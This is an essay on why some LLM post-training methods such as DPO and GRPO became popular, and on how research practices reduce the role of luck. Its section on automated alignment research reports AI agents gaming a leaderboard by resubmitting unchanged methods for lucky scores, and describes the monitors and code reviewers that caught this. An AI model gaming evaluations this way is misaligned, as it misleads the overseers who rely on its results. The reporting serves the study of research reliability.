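DPO could have been adopted more widely than SLiC-HF for reasons unrelated to hyperparameters. It may have been the better method. It may have needed less compute or been easier to code, or training libraries may have supported it sooner. A famous model trained with DPO may have drawn attention to it, and early users may have attracted later ones. These explanations overlap, because a simple method gets into libraries sooner, and a method in a library is more likely to be used to train a famous model. But they predict different orders of events, so the dates of papers, code and models can be evidence against some of them.

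### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from choosing what others have chosen:

$$U_A=a+r\,n_A,\qquad U_B=b+r\,n_B$$

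A person's total benefit from a technology, U, is how well it suits them by itself (a for technology A, b for technology B) plus r for each of the n people who adopted it earlier. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead in adopters, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b − a)/r. From then on everyone chooses A, and the market is locked in. If r were zero, each technology would end up with about half the users.

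Suppose people who prefer one technology switch to the other once it leads by ten users. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of taking over, but if the first three people happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 65%. Quality matters too. If A needs a lead of only five to win over B's supporters, while B needs 15 to win over A's, A takes over 75% of the time, and B, though less attractive, still takes over the other 25%.

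When many people use a training method, new users benefit from debugged code, tutorials, published hyperparameters and colleagues who can help. A popular method gets more hyperparameter sweeps, so its next user starts from better settings, and an advantage that began with lucky tuning can grow.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare, because people who would gain from a better technology have a reason to organize a switch. Switching is fairly easy in post-training. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* describes the field as moving through "successive centers of gravity", first PPO, then DPO-style methods. GRPO has since become a favourite too. With changes this frequent, an early lead might determine which method is popular for a year or two, but probably not permanently.

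### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the key algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications involved. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be much better at them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

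Hooker's explanation, unlike Arthur's, doesn't require people to benefit from each other's choices. Developers who never communicate can still choose the same method if they all have the same tools. If her explanation is right, the methods developers adopt should change when their tools change.

In reinforcement learning for language models, adoption also seems to depend on how easily a method runs on available hardware and software. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato described running PPO on models of around 100 billion parameters at CarperAI, an early open RLHF group. The team typically used about 100 GPUs and never found an efficient way to copy updated weights from the training software to the separate software that generated answers. DPO generates no answers during training, so hobbyists could run it on gaming graphics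 cards.

The tools have improved since then. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes settings for reproducing R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without SFT first. One line of them turns on vLLM, a fast engine for generating text. Tools like this reduce the compute needed to run both PPO and GRPO without changing the algorithms.

### SLiC-HF and DPO

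Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published their method on 17 May 2023, 12 days before the DPO paper. Its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first term, a "hinge" loss, pushes the preferred answer's log-probability above the rejected one's until the gap reaches δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to this term once the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the model to imitate a chosen answer y_ref. This keeps the model from drifting, as the reference model does in DPO.

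The documentation for PyTorch, a neural network library, compares DPO to logistic regression and SLiC to a support vector machine, two standard classification methods that often give similar results. The DPO and SLiC papers differed more in what accompanied the loss function than in the loss function itself.

| | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the language model in memory during training | One | Two, or one if the reference model runs beforehand |
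| Tasks in the paper | Summaries | Summaries, dialogue, film reviews |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Software | Google's T5X | PyTorch |
| Code in the paper | None | The loss function |
| Support in TRL | An option in the DPO trainer | Its own trainer from summer 2023 |

Simplicity explains DPO's wider adoption better than memory use does, since SLiC-HF needed no more memory than DPO, but its main version had more steps. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human preferences, had the SFT model write eight summaries of each post, and ran a knockout tournament among the summaries to produce training pairs.

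They also tried a version as simple as DPO that trained directly on the human comparisons. Its summaries kept getting longer during training. The checkpoint chosen as best using the ranking model beat human-written summaries 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the main version. The same ranking model judged the summaries, so both figures may be too high. They described the simple version as a good candidate for quick experiments. Rafailov and colleagues presented the equivalent procedure as their main method and derived it from the RLHF objective, which probably made it more appealing.

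The evidence for the two methods' quality was about equally strong in May 2023. Human judges preferred summaries from a SLiC-HF model with 770 million parameters to those from OpenAI's 2020 PPO model, which was about eight times larger, by 66% to 34%. But SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, and when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two models did about equally well. They also used OpenAI's existing PPO summaries instead of training PPO themselves, because they considered it hard to tune.

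Later evidence favours DPO over SLiC-HF. In the paper that introduced SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that SLiC-HF scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. They trained on fixed preference pairs, so the result mainly counts against the simple version of SLiC-HF.

Software probably gave DPO an early advantage. The reference code from Rafailov and colleagues works with any Hugging Face model that predicts text one token at a time, including the Llama and Mistral models that most open developers were using. Zhao and colleagues used T5, an older Google design with a separate network for reading the input. Hugging Face then added a DPO trainer to its TRL library (*v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*) before any well-known model had used DPO.

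SLiC-HF did not stay at this disadvantage for long. In September 2023, Google researchers proposed RSO, which combined the hinge loss with a reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* shows that users can switch to this loss by changing one argument. The loss has still never become popular, and missing software does not easily explain why.

The hinge loss may still have suffered from a bad default. In TRL's version, the margin is 1/β and β defaults to 0.1, so the default margin is 10. Zhao and colleagues used 1, though the two aren't directly comparable because TRL measures the gap relative to the reference model. With TRL's default, training keeps widening the gap for a pair until the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Someone who changed only the loss type could easily have got poor results and blamed the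 hinge loss.

Names can also distort the record of which methods are used. A developer who chooses SLiC's loss in TRL still uses the "DPO trainer" and may well report having used DPO.

Castricato had been enthusiastic about ILQL, a 2022 method that applies reinforcement learning to a fixed dataset. He told Interconnects that it would have been "the DPO that everyone uses" if it had come out a week after ChatGPT. He also thought it caught on as much as it did mainly because CarperAI had put it in its own library, TRLX, which is first-hand evidence that library support matters. His claim about timing is weaker, because he acknowledged that ILQL was more complicated than DPO and had stability problems. SLiC-HF also came out at almost exactly the same time as DPO but was adopted less widely.

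### PPO and GRPO

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. Over the next eleven months, its best-known users were DeepSeek and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which used it for the Qwen2.5-Math models. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, in January 2025, and Hugging Face added a GRPO trainer to TRL the same month.

The front page of Hugging Face's *TRL* library reflects GRPO's change in standing. An older version named SFT, PPO and DPO as the main techniques, with GRPO only in the list of trainers. By version 1.0, released in March 2026, GRPO had replaced PPO as one of the three.

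GRPO's lower memory use is a real advantage. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen model takes about 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 112 GB for each network in training and 14 GB for the frozen reference model. PPO trains a value network of the same size alongside the policy, so it needs about 238 GB in total, compared with 126 GB for GRPO. Two 80-GB GPUs could therefore hold GRPO's networks but would need memory-saving techniques to hold PPO's, and both methods need additional memory for processing and generating text.

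But GRPO saved just as much memory in February 2024 as in January 2025, so this doesn't explain why it took off when it did. It also doesn't explain why developers chose GRPO over other methods without a value network. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, is a close relative that researchers at the AI company Cohere recommended for RLHF, also in February 2024. It compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G and a mean of r̄, the score is:

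$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

GRPO scores an answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 16 answers per prompt, as in TRL's R1-Zero settings, this score differs from RLOO's only by that division and a constant factor of 1.07. The algorithms also differ because GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule.

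Hugging Face added RLOO to TRL in June 2024, about seven months before GRPO, and reported that it used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO. RLOO's code was also simple, but it did not become nearly as popular as GRPO. The most obvious thing it lacked was a prominent model trained with it, as R1 was with GRPO.

Comparing RLOO with GRPO suggests that R1's fame contributed more to GRPO's sudden rise than cost or software did, but other differences may have played a part. Hugging Face presented RLOO as a way to train chat models, and many developers were happy using DPO for that. R1, by contrast, created a sudden demand for reasoning training. GRPO's differences from RLOO may also help in practice.

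Copying a famous model's training method can be sensible. R1 was strong evidence that GRPO could train a very large model to reason, and most teams couldn't afford to test that themselves. But it was not evidence that GRPO was better than PPO. Another team soon used PPO to match a public DeepSeek result, starting from the same base model, so PPO might have worked as well for the developers who followed DeepSeek.

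### What the model reports record

Reports on open models are the best record of what developers actually adopted.

| Model | Date | Training after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then PPO |
| Tülu 3.1 | February 2025 | DPO, then GRPO |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | APO, a variant of DPO |
| Olmo 3 reasoning models | November 2025 | DPO, then a modified GRPO |

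Meta explored PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO because it found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta reported its DPO learning rate (10⁻⁵, 20 times Zephyr's) but not its PPO scores or how it had tuned PPO, so readers can't tell how fair the comparison was.

The Allen Institute for AI released both Tülu models, one before R1 and the other after. The model card for Tülu 3.1 attributes its improvement to the final reinforcement learning stage, where the team switched from PPO to GRPO and tuned the hyperparameters further. Because the team changed both at once, the improvement is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. Someone who remembers only the switch could easily attribute the whole improvement to GRPO.

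DPO has remained in use alongside reinforcement learning. In his textbook, Lambert judges DPO-type methods "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in quality, but notes that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple. A team can quickly try new data with DPO, and he considers data far more important than the choice of algorithm. In his lecture on DPO, he gives two more examples from late 2025, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, though he thinks DPO produces good models rather than the very best ones.

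He also expects reinforcement learning to extend its lead, because developers are investing in it for reasoning models and the resulting software will make it easier to train models on human preferences too. This is close to Arthur's mechanism, except that the benefit comes from people using the same algorithms for a different purpose.

How well a method works also depends on the rest of the training process. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes two SFT models, one of which was worse than the other before DPO but much better after both had gone through it. A team that chose the better SFT model before trying DPO would have ended up with the worse final model. Lambert thinks DPO works particularly well for models like Olmo, which learn from the outputs of many other models, and may help less for models with cleaner training data.

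Closed laboratories disclose very little about their training. OpenAI described in detail how it used PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, but a year later it did not disclose how it trained GPT-4. By early 2024, Castricato, who knew the field well, had no idea whether OpenAI still used PPO. The record of adoption therefore mostly covers open models. This probably makes low cost and library support look more important than they are, since the largest closed laboratories have more compute and can build their own software.

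### When two teams find the same recipe

The best evidence against a large role for chance comes from the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Both teams treated answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as preferred and answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version as rejected. According to Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, the teams developed this pairing "concurrently and independently".

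The idea behind it is the delta learning hypothesis, which Scott Geng and colleagues developed in early 2025. Under this hypothesis, the quality gap between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is. Geng and Lambert illustrate it with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K before the experiment.

| Further training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model | 70.3% |
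| SFT on answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the larger model's answers to the smaller one's | 81.5% |

The standard Tülu 3 recipe drew its answers from 22 models, many of them large, and used GPT-4o to judge those answers. Geng's simpler recipe used two small Qwen models and always treated the larger one's answer as better, so it needed no judge. Tülu improved when it learned the difference between the two models, although imitating either one made it worse.

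Two teams are much less likely than one to have reached a recipe by accident. If either team had happened to try something else that year, the other would still have found the pairing, and the pairing would probably have reached other developers by now. The dates also fit Lambert's account. SmolLM3 came out in July 2025, the same month as Geng's paper and four months before Olmo 3, so its team couldn't have copied either publication.

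The exact match in models is less surprising than it looks. Qwen 3 came in six standard sizes, which make 15 possible pairs. Two teams choosing at random would pick the same pair one time in 15, but both chose the largest and the smallest, the obvious choice for anyone who wants a big gap.

The teams also used similar losses, had access to the same new family of models and had read much of the same research. Lambert had worked on Zephyr with Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching, who later worked on SmolLM3. Teams with the same background can agree because they share good evidence or because they overlooked the same things, so their agreement doesn't show that the pairing is the best available. People also notice when teams agree, but nobody counts the teams that solved the same problem differently.

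The rival algorithms appeared close together too. SLiC-HF and DPO were 12 days apart, and the papers recommending GRPO and RLOO for language models came out in the same month. Researchers would probably have had preference training without reinforcement learning in 2023 even if nobody had invented DPO, and reinforcement learning without a value network in 2024 even if nobody had invented GRPO. Chance could more easily have affected which version became standard, and therefore which loss, default settings and software most people used.

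## Which research practices reduce the role of luck, and what do they cost?

Most teams find out what works by ablation, usually changing one component of a training recipe at a time. This shows whether the component helps at the team's current settings, but it can mislead when the component changes which settings are best.

Suppose a team has tuned its recipe, settled on a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and then tries a new component that makes every update larger.

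| Learning rate | Score without the component | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 58 | 66 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 62 | 62 |

Suppose a team tests a component at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, finds that it makes no difference and drops it. Another team already uses the component at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. It removes the component, loses 8 points and decides the component is essential. When the learning rate is tuned separately for the versions with and without the component, the component adds 4 points.

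Statisticians say two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Catching every interaction among ten yes-or-no choices would take 1,024 runs, one for each combination, while changing one choice at a time takes 11. A compromise is to retune only the learning rate after each change, which takes 33 runs if there are three rates to try.

### How open teams decide what to test

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3. It recommends changing one thing at a time but warns that components often interact. The team tested each promising change against the current recipe and, if it helped, added it to the recipe before the next test. They ran over 100 ablations. Before SFT began, ablations, debugging and one restart had taken 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as much as the main training run.

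For preference training, SmolLM3's developers compared several losses, chose APO-Zero, and then swept the learning rate and β for that loss. In that order, they might have rejected another loss only because it needed a different learning rate. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately on larger models, APO-Zero finished in the weaker group for chat. Both results could be right, since SmolLM3's developers were mainly measuring instruction following and reasoning.

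Hugging Face also advises that if a change hurts a small model, researchers can safely rule it out for a large one, while a change that helps needs more testing. This saves compute, but nobody corrects a mistaken rejection. In the programming experiments of Xu and colleagues, PPO did slightly worse than SFT at 7 billion parameters but clearly better at 34 billion. The advice may be safer for initial training, which is what most of the SmolLM3 ablations were about.

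The Allen Institute for AI has moved from copying settings to searching for them. *OLMo* (2024) gives a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the institute's first open model. That rate came from Tülu 2, whose developers had taken it from Zephyr. A year later, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reported that the new models needed much higher learning rates than the institute's recipe for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the team tried five DPO learning rates and found that 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the first model's rate, worked best.

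*Olmo 3* tested data sources for SFT by adding up to 100,000 examples from each to a fixed set of 100,000. Each source generally helped on at least one test, so the team included some of everything. This is a very weak filter, because a useless source would beat the baseline on at least one of nine tests 511 times out of 512 if the scores varied independently. Some gains were far too large to be noise, though. One set of instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, which tests that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4. The additions also made the dataset up to twice as large, so part of the average improvement may come from having more data of any kind.

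### What each remedy fixes

| Practice | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | A neglected baseline | A sweep for every method |
| Several seeds | Lucky and unlucky runs | A full run for every repeat |
| Publishing every run | Failures that a team leaves out | Record-keeping |
| Choosing on one test and reporting another | Settings that suit only the first test | More good tests |
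| Registering plans | Tests and explanations picked after the results | Less freedom to follow surprises |
| A second codebase | Software bugs | Engineers' time |

Equal tuning has the best evidence, since many post-training gains shrank once somebody tuned the baseline. It can be fairly cheap for SFT. *Olmo 3* reports trying four learning rates on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours each. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the sweep cost about $74,000, or 2.7% of the model's $2.75 million total. The sweep also produced the final SFT model, which was a weighted average of two models trained at different rates.

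Repeating every setting with several seeds takes a lot of compute, but teams can repeat only the best settings. Testing nine settings once and then running the best two with three new seeds takes 15 runs, compared with 27 for running all nine with three seeds. The new runs should be scored separately from the first ones, which were used to pick the winners. The OLMo 2 developers tried five SFT learning rates and ran one more seed at the best one. If all five rates had been equally good, the winning score would have been 1.16 standard deviations too high on average, and averaging it with the second run would have removed only half of that error.

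Publishing every run takes almost no extra compute and lets readers see how much tuning a team did. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another family of open models, includes sweeps of the learning rate, β and batch size for several forms of DPO. These records are already hard to use because the team ran the sweeps on unfinished models with older versions of the tests, so readers can compare scores only within the same table. Even complete records from one team would leave out other teams' failures.

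The *Olmo 3* team reserved four benchmarks that it did not run on its base models before release. The larger model beat Marin, another fully open model of the same size, on all four. But it led by only 2.9 points on the reserved mathematics test, compared with 12.6 on the mathematics tests the team used during development. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but the smaller one is probably a better guide to how the model does on unfamiliar mathematics.

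Registering a plan means writing down the hypothesis, the settings to try and the deciding test before seeing any results. Researchers can register the final comparison, though not all of their exploratory tuning. Registering takes little effort, and it would prevent HARKing as long as somebody checks the paper against the plan. There is much less evidence that registration improves machine learning research than that equal tuning does.

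A second codebase can reveal errors that extra seeds never would, as when Limozin and colleagues used one to confirm their repairs to SFT. The SmolLM3 developers found such an error by accident. Their runs kept crashing, and they suspected DeepSpeed, the training library, so they switched to another way of dividing the work among GPUs. The loss changed dramatically. This time the fault was in the replacement, which was storing weights and gradients with too little precision. When two programs disagree, engineers still have to find out which one is at fault.

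Some bugs don't affect benchmark scores. Another error had stripped every SmolLM3 training example of the instructions that told the model which character to play. Hugging Face discovered it by chatting with the model, which would not talk like a pirate. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark results.

### Measuring how much a method needs tuning

The sensitivity measure from Adkins and colleagues is the gap between a method's average score when tuned for each task and its average with the best single choice of settings:

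$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

E is a set of tasks, and Γ(e, h) is the score on task e with settings h, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results on that task becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Suppose one choice of settings scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the best single choice averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

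The team used this measure to compare versions of PPO on five simulated robots, with 625 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each. The experiments took about 4.5 GPU-years. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, which had also helped PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, raised the tuned score more than it raised the sensitivity. Two methods that rescale advantages by percentiles raised the sensitivity more than they raised the tuned score.

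The best single-choice score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so these results show how each method affects users who tune for each task and users who keep one good default. Rescaling within each batch helped both groups. The percentile methods helped users who tune but hurt those who keep one default.

Adkins and colleagues also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune for each task to get 95% of the fully tuned score. Tuning three of the four captured nearly all of the benefit for some versions of PPO, while all four mattered for others. Both measures depend on the choice of tasks and the range of settings, and the team warn that someone could make a method look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which any setting works.

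Tang and Zhang analyse how much data it takes to tune hyperparameters. Trying three values for each of m hyperparameters gives 3ᵐ combinations. In supervised learning, every combination can use the same training examples and validation set, so the data needed grows only with the logarithm of 3ᵐ, which is proportional to m. In reinforcement learning, each combination has to collect its own experience, so the data needed grows with 3ᵐ.

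They also prove that no general tuning procedure can guarantee a much better result than dividing the experience equally among all the combinations, because a combination that starts badly might finish first. This worst-case result assumes the procedure knows nothing about how the algorithm works. The contrast with supervised learning is in data rather than compute, since an SFT sweep with 81 combinations can reuse one dataset but still has to train 81 models.

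### Should ease of tuning count as quality?

Tang and Zhang include the whole hyperparameter search when they evaluate an algorithm, so ease of tuning counts as part of its quality. In their experiments with two forms of PPO, tuning one or two well-chosen hyperparameters usually gave more improvement for the amount of searching than tuning all four.

Counting the whole hyperparameter search against a method overstates the tuning its users need to do if they can copy published settings. But copying works only if the method has low sensitivity, meaning that the same settings suit different tasks. A method with twenty hyperparameters and a reliable default can be easier to use than one with a single hyperparameter that needs adjusting for every new model.

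Ease of tuning should therefore count when comparing techniques, but combining it with peak performance in one number would hide the different needs of hobbyists and large laboratories. Reporting the default and tuned scores side by side serves both groups. Reporting both matters even more when bad settings cause damage that users won't notice, such as when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals without lowering its ordinary scores.

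### Choosing from partial results

Teams can save compute by starting many runs and finishing only the most promising. Tang and Zhang's theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed to work, but training is often more predictable than the worst case. In Mahadik and colleagues' DPO sweep, for example, an early ranking of the settings was a good guide to the final one.

It is riskier to assume that the model that scores best after one training stage will still be best after the next. Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning (GRPO), and found that high scores after the first stage did not reliably lead to high scores after the second. Training only on short examples could improve the SFT score but often gave a worse final model than training on examples of varied length. Some models with improved SFT scores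 ended up much worse than models that had skipped SFT.

Two other measurements, loss on reasoning examples kept out of training and pass@k with a large k, predicted the final results better, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.5. Mahadik and colleagues found that held-out loss was a poor guide for DPO, so a shortcut that works at one stage needs checking before anyone relies on it at another. That checking can take a lot of compute. Kang et al. used more than a million GPU-hours, not far below the 1.4 million used for the whole of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

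### Alignment experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the results on a forum and a leaderboard.

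Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The agents saw what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score they had closed on each one, and tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. This rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and none scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests.

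Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between the agents and the human ideas as a direct contest, partly because the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy results. If every method were equally good, the best of 150 single results would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would be only about 0.6 above it. Noise therefore gives the agents an advantage of about two standard deviations, before counting their chance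 to learn from failed attempts.

The team took several precautions against overfitting:

- The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the operating system blocked their access to a further benchmark for each problem.
- Before training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result.
- A separate model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied a stronger model's answers or didn't match the description.

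The hidden benchmarks provide the best evidence that the improvements were real. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,024 if the methods had no general effect. The team then used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed Anthropic's Petri audits as another independent test. In those audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

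The check for lost abilities was weaker because, with only 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on IFEval fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within its margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance.

### Do agents reduce luck or multiply the tries?

Agents make it cheaper to test a method fairly. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the GPU, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. If an agent keeps complete records, everyone can also see how many attempts came before the successful one, which is rarely possible with human research.

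The same low cost makes it easy to keep rerunning a method until it gets a lucky score. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, monitors flagged 39 for cheating, and in 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Human teams do much the same thing when they rerun a method and report the best seed, and usually no monitor is checking for it.

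More attempts don't necessarily mean more variety. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the research the agents had read. If earlier researchers had dismissed a good method because of a bad learning rate, agents that follow the literature might well ignore it too. On two problems, though, the agents switched from SFT to preference training when it worked better.

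In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose the data, learning rate and other settings for five rounds of supervised fine-tuning, aiming to improve a model in five subjects at once. The best system raised scores on hidden tests by an average of 2.3 points, and another lowered them slightly. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, scores on the visible tests peaked before the last round, so continuing often did harm.

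These results also show how much a team can raise its reported gain by selecting rounds on the final test. The 2.3-point average gain comes from picking the round that did best on the visible tests. Picking each subject's best round by its hidden score would have raised the average to 4.1 points. No single model achieved that, because the figure combines different rounds, but a careless reader could mistake it for the system's real performance.

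Agents therefore reduce the role of luck if the team uses the cheap runs to tune rival techniques and repeat results, and then tests the winner on something new. If the team reports only the best result, agents increase the role of luck. New tests can also become targets for optimization. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but this time the agent was optimizing for the score on Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as the independent check.

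*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more basic concern that humans and agents may overlook the same errors in research that is hard to judge. If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, more runs will only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

### When a full sweep costs too much

Laboratories can fairly object to the cost of sweeping their largest runs, but the objection is weaker for SFT and DPO than for initial training. Hugging Face notes that post-training runs are usually short enough for full learning-rate sweeps, and the Olmo 3 developers ran them on a 32-billion-parameter model.

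Long reinforcement learning runs are expensive to repeat. After the release of Olmo 3, the *Olmo 3* team continued their best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at their assumed price. Repeating that extension with nine settings would cost about $2 million, almost three-quarters of what they estimate for the original model. They instead tried several shorter runs and extended the best one. This was sensible, although a run that improved more slowly at first might have overtaken it.

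Tuning on smaller models is the usual alternative. The Olmo 3 team developed their recipe at 7 billion parameters or fewer but swept the learning rate again at 32 billion. That is a good precaution, since the best DPO settings can change a great deal between model sizes. A team without the compute for even a small sweep on the large model can try two or three learning rates near the predicted best for part of a training run.

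How much tuning a team needs to do also depends on what it wants to claim. A lab that only wants a good model can stop when the model is good enough, because it doesn't need to know whether another method would have done as well. A team that wants to show one method beats another needs to tune both, but it can do so on models small enough for a hyperparameter sweep and limit its claim to those sizes.
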